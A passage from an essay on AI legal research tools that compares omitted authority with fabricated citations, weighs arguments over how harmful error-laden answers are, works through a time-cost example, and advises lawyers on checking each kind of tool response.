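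An omission is also less likely than a fabricated citation to reach a judge's attention as an AI problem. Anyone can look up a citation to see whether the case exists, and courts increasingly expect opponents to do so. The ABA Journal reports that in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked the other side's citations, which turned out not to exist. To notice a missing case, the opponent or the judge has to research the question independently. Lawyers missed cases long before they used AI, so a judge who finds the missing case may simply apply it and rule against the party that omitted it, without asking how the omission happened.

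Hicks describes Harvey's tests of AI-written briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points they didn't need to or left out strong arguments made in earlier filings. A citation lookup can catch a fake case and a citator can catch an overturned one, but Hicks suggests that only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch a weak argument.

None of this shows that omissions are more common or more harmful than fabrications in legal work. The database leaves out undetected fabrications too, and nobody knows how many filings involve AI. A researcher could get a rough idea of how common omissions are by counting how often courts rely on binding authority that a party failed to cite, and checking whether that became more common as lawyers adopted AI.

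### Is an answer with an error still useful?

In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024), Mike Dahn of Thomson Reuters argues that error rates exaggerate the harm. He divides errors into three types. Some answers are correct but cite the wrong source, and a lawyer discovers the mistake when she opens that source. Others contain one wrong statement among correct ones, and the contradiction is often obvious. A few are entirely wrong, and Dahn concedes that reading the cited sources doesn't always reveal this.

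Dahn argues that even a flawed answer can give a lawyer an overview, alert her to related issues and lead her to the right cases sooner. Dahn compares AI answers to treatises, which lawyers value even though they are sometimes wrong or out of date, but accepts that lawyers would need to check every answer even if only 1% had errors.

Magesh and colleagues counter that a lawyer who has to verify every proposition and citation loses the time the tool was supposed to save. In a rough example with invented times, she loses most of it but not all. Suppose a question takes her 90 minutes without AI, 40 to find the cases and 50 to read them. With the tool, she gets an answer in 5 minutes, still spends 50 reading the cases, and spends 15 on a separate search for anything missing. That takes 70 minutes and saves 20, whereas relying on the answer unchecked would have saved 85.

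If she discovers after 25 minutes of reading that the answer is wrong and starts again, the question takes 120 minutes, a loss of 30. The tool then saves time on average only if fewer than 40% of its answers fail in this way. So checking removes most of the time saved, and Dahn is right that she would have had to read the cases anyway. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) quotes Magesh and colleagues as writing that the products can offer considerable value as the first step of research.

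Dahn's argument is weaker when applied to omissions. Dahn mentions that a tool may give a less complete answer when someone asks the same question again, but none of the three types of error covers an answer that is true but incomplete. Reading the cited cases may not reveal that another case is missing. The citators and other research methods that Dahn recommends might find it, but only if the lawyer keeps searching once she has an answer that seems good. *Farris* shows that an experienced lawyer may not open the cases the tool cited.

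### Handling each type of response

Before asking the tool a question whose answer will reach a client or a court, a lawyer should write down what a full answer would need to cover, such as which court's decisions are binding, the relevant date and each element of the claim. If she waits until she has read the answer, she will probably list only what it covers.

- If the tool refuses, she should note what it searched and when, then search again by a different method. If that finds nothing either, her memo should state which sources she searched and on what date, not that no authority exists.
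- If the tool asks for a fact, she should supply it. If the client doesn't know, she can ask for the answer under each possibility.
- If a claim has no citation, she should treat it as a lead and look for current authority that supports it. If she finds none, she should delete the claim.
- If the answer is true and cited but covers only part of her list, she can keep the part that survives checking and research the rest separately.
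- If the answer appears complete, she should open every source it relies on and check that each is still good law. She should also run at least one search for the best authority against her client.
- If a source is fake or doesn't support the claim, she should remove the claim along with the citation unless she finds other authority for it, and check the rest of the answer more carefully. If the error is already in a court filing, she should tell the court and the other side immediately. In two 2026 cases that Vaquill describes, federal appeals courts indicated that the lawyers might have received lighter sanctions if they had been more candid.
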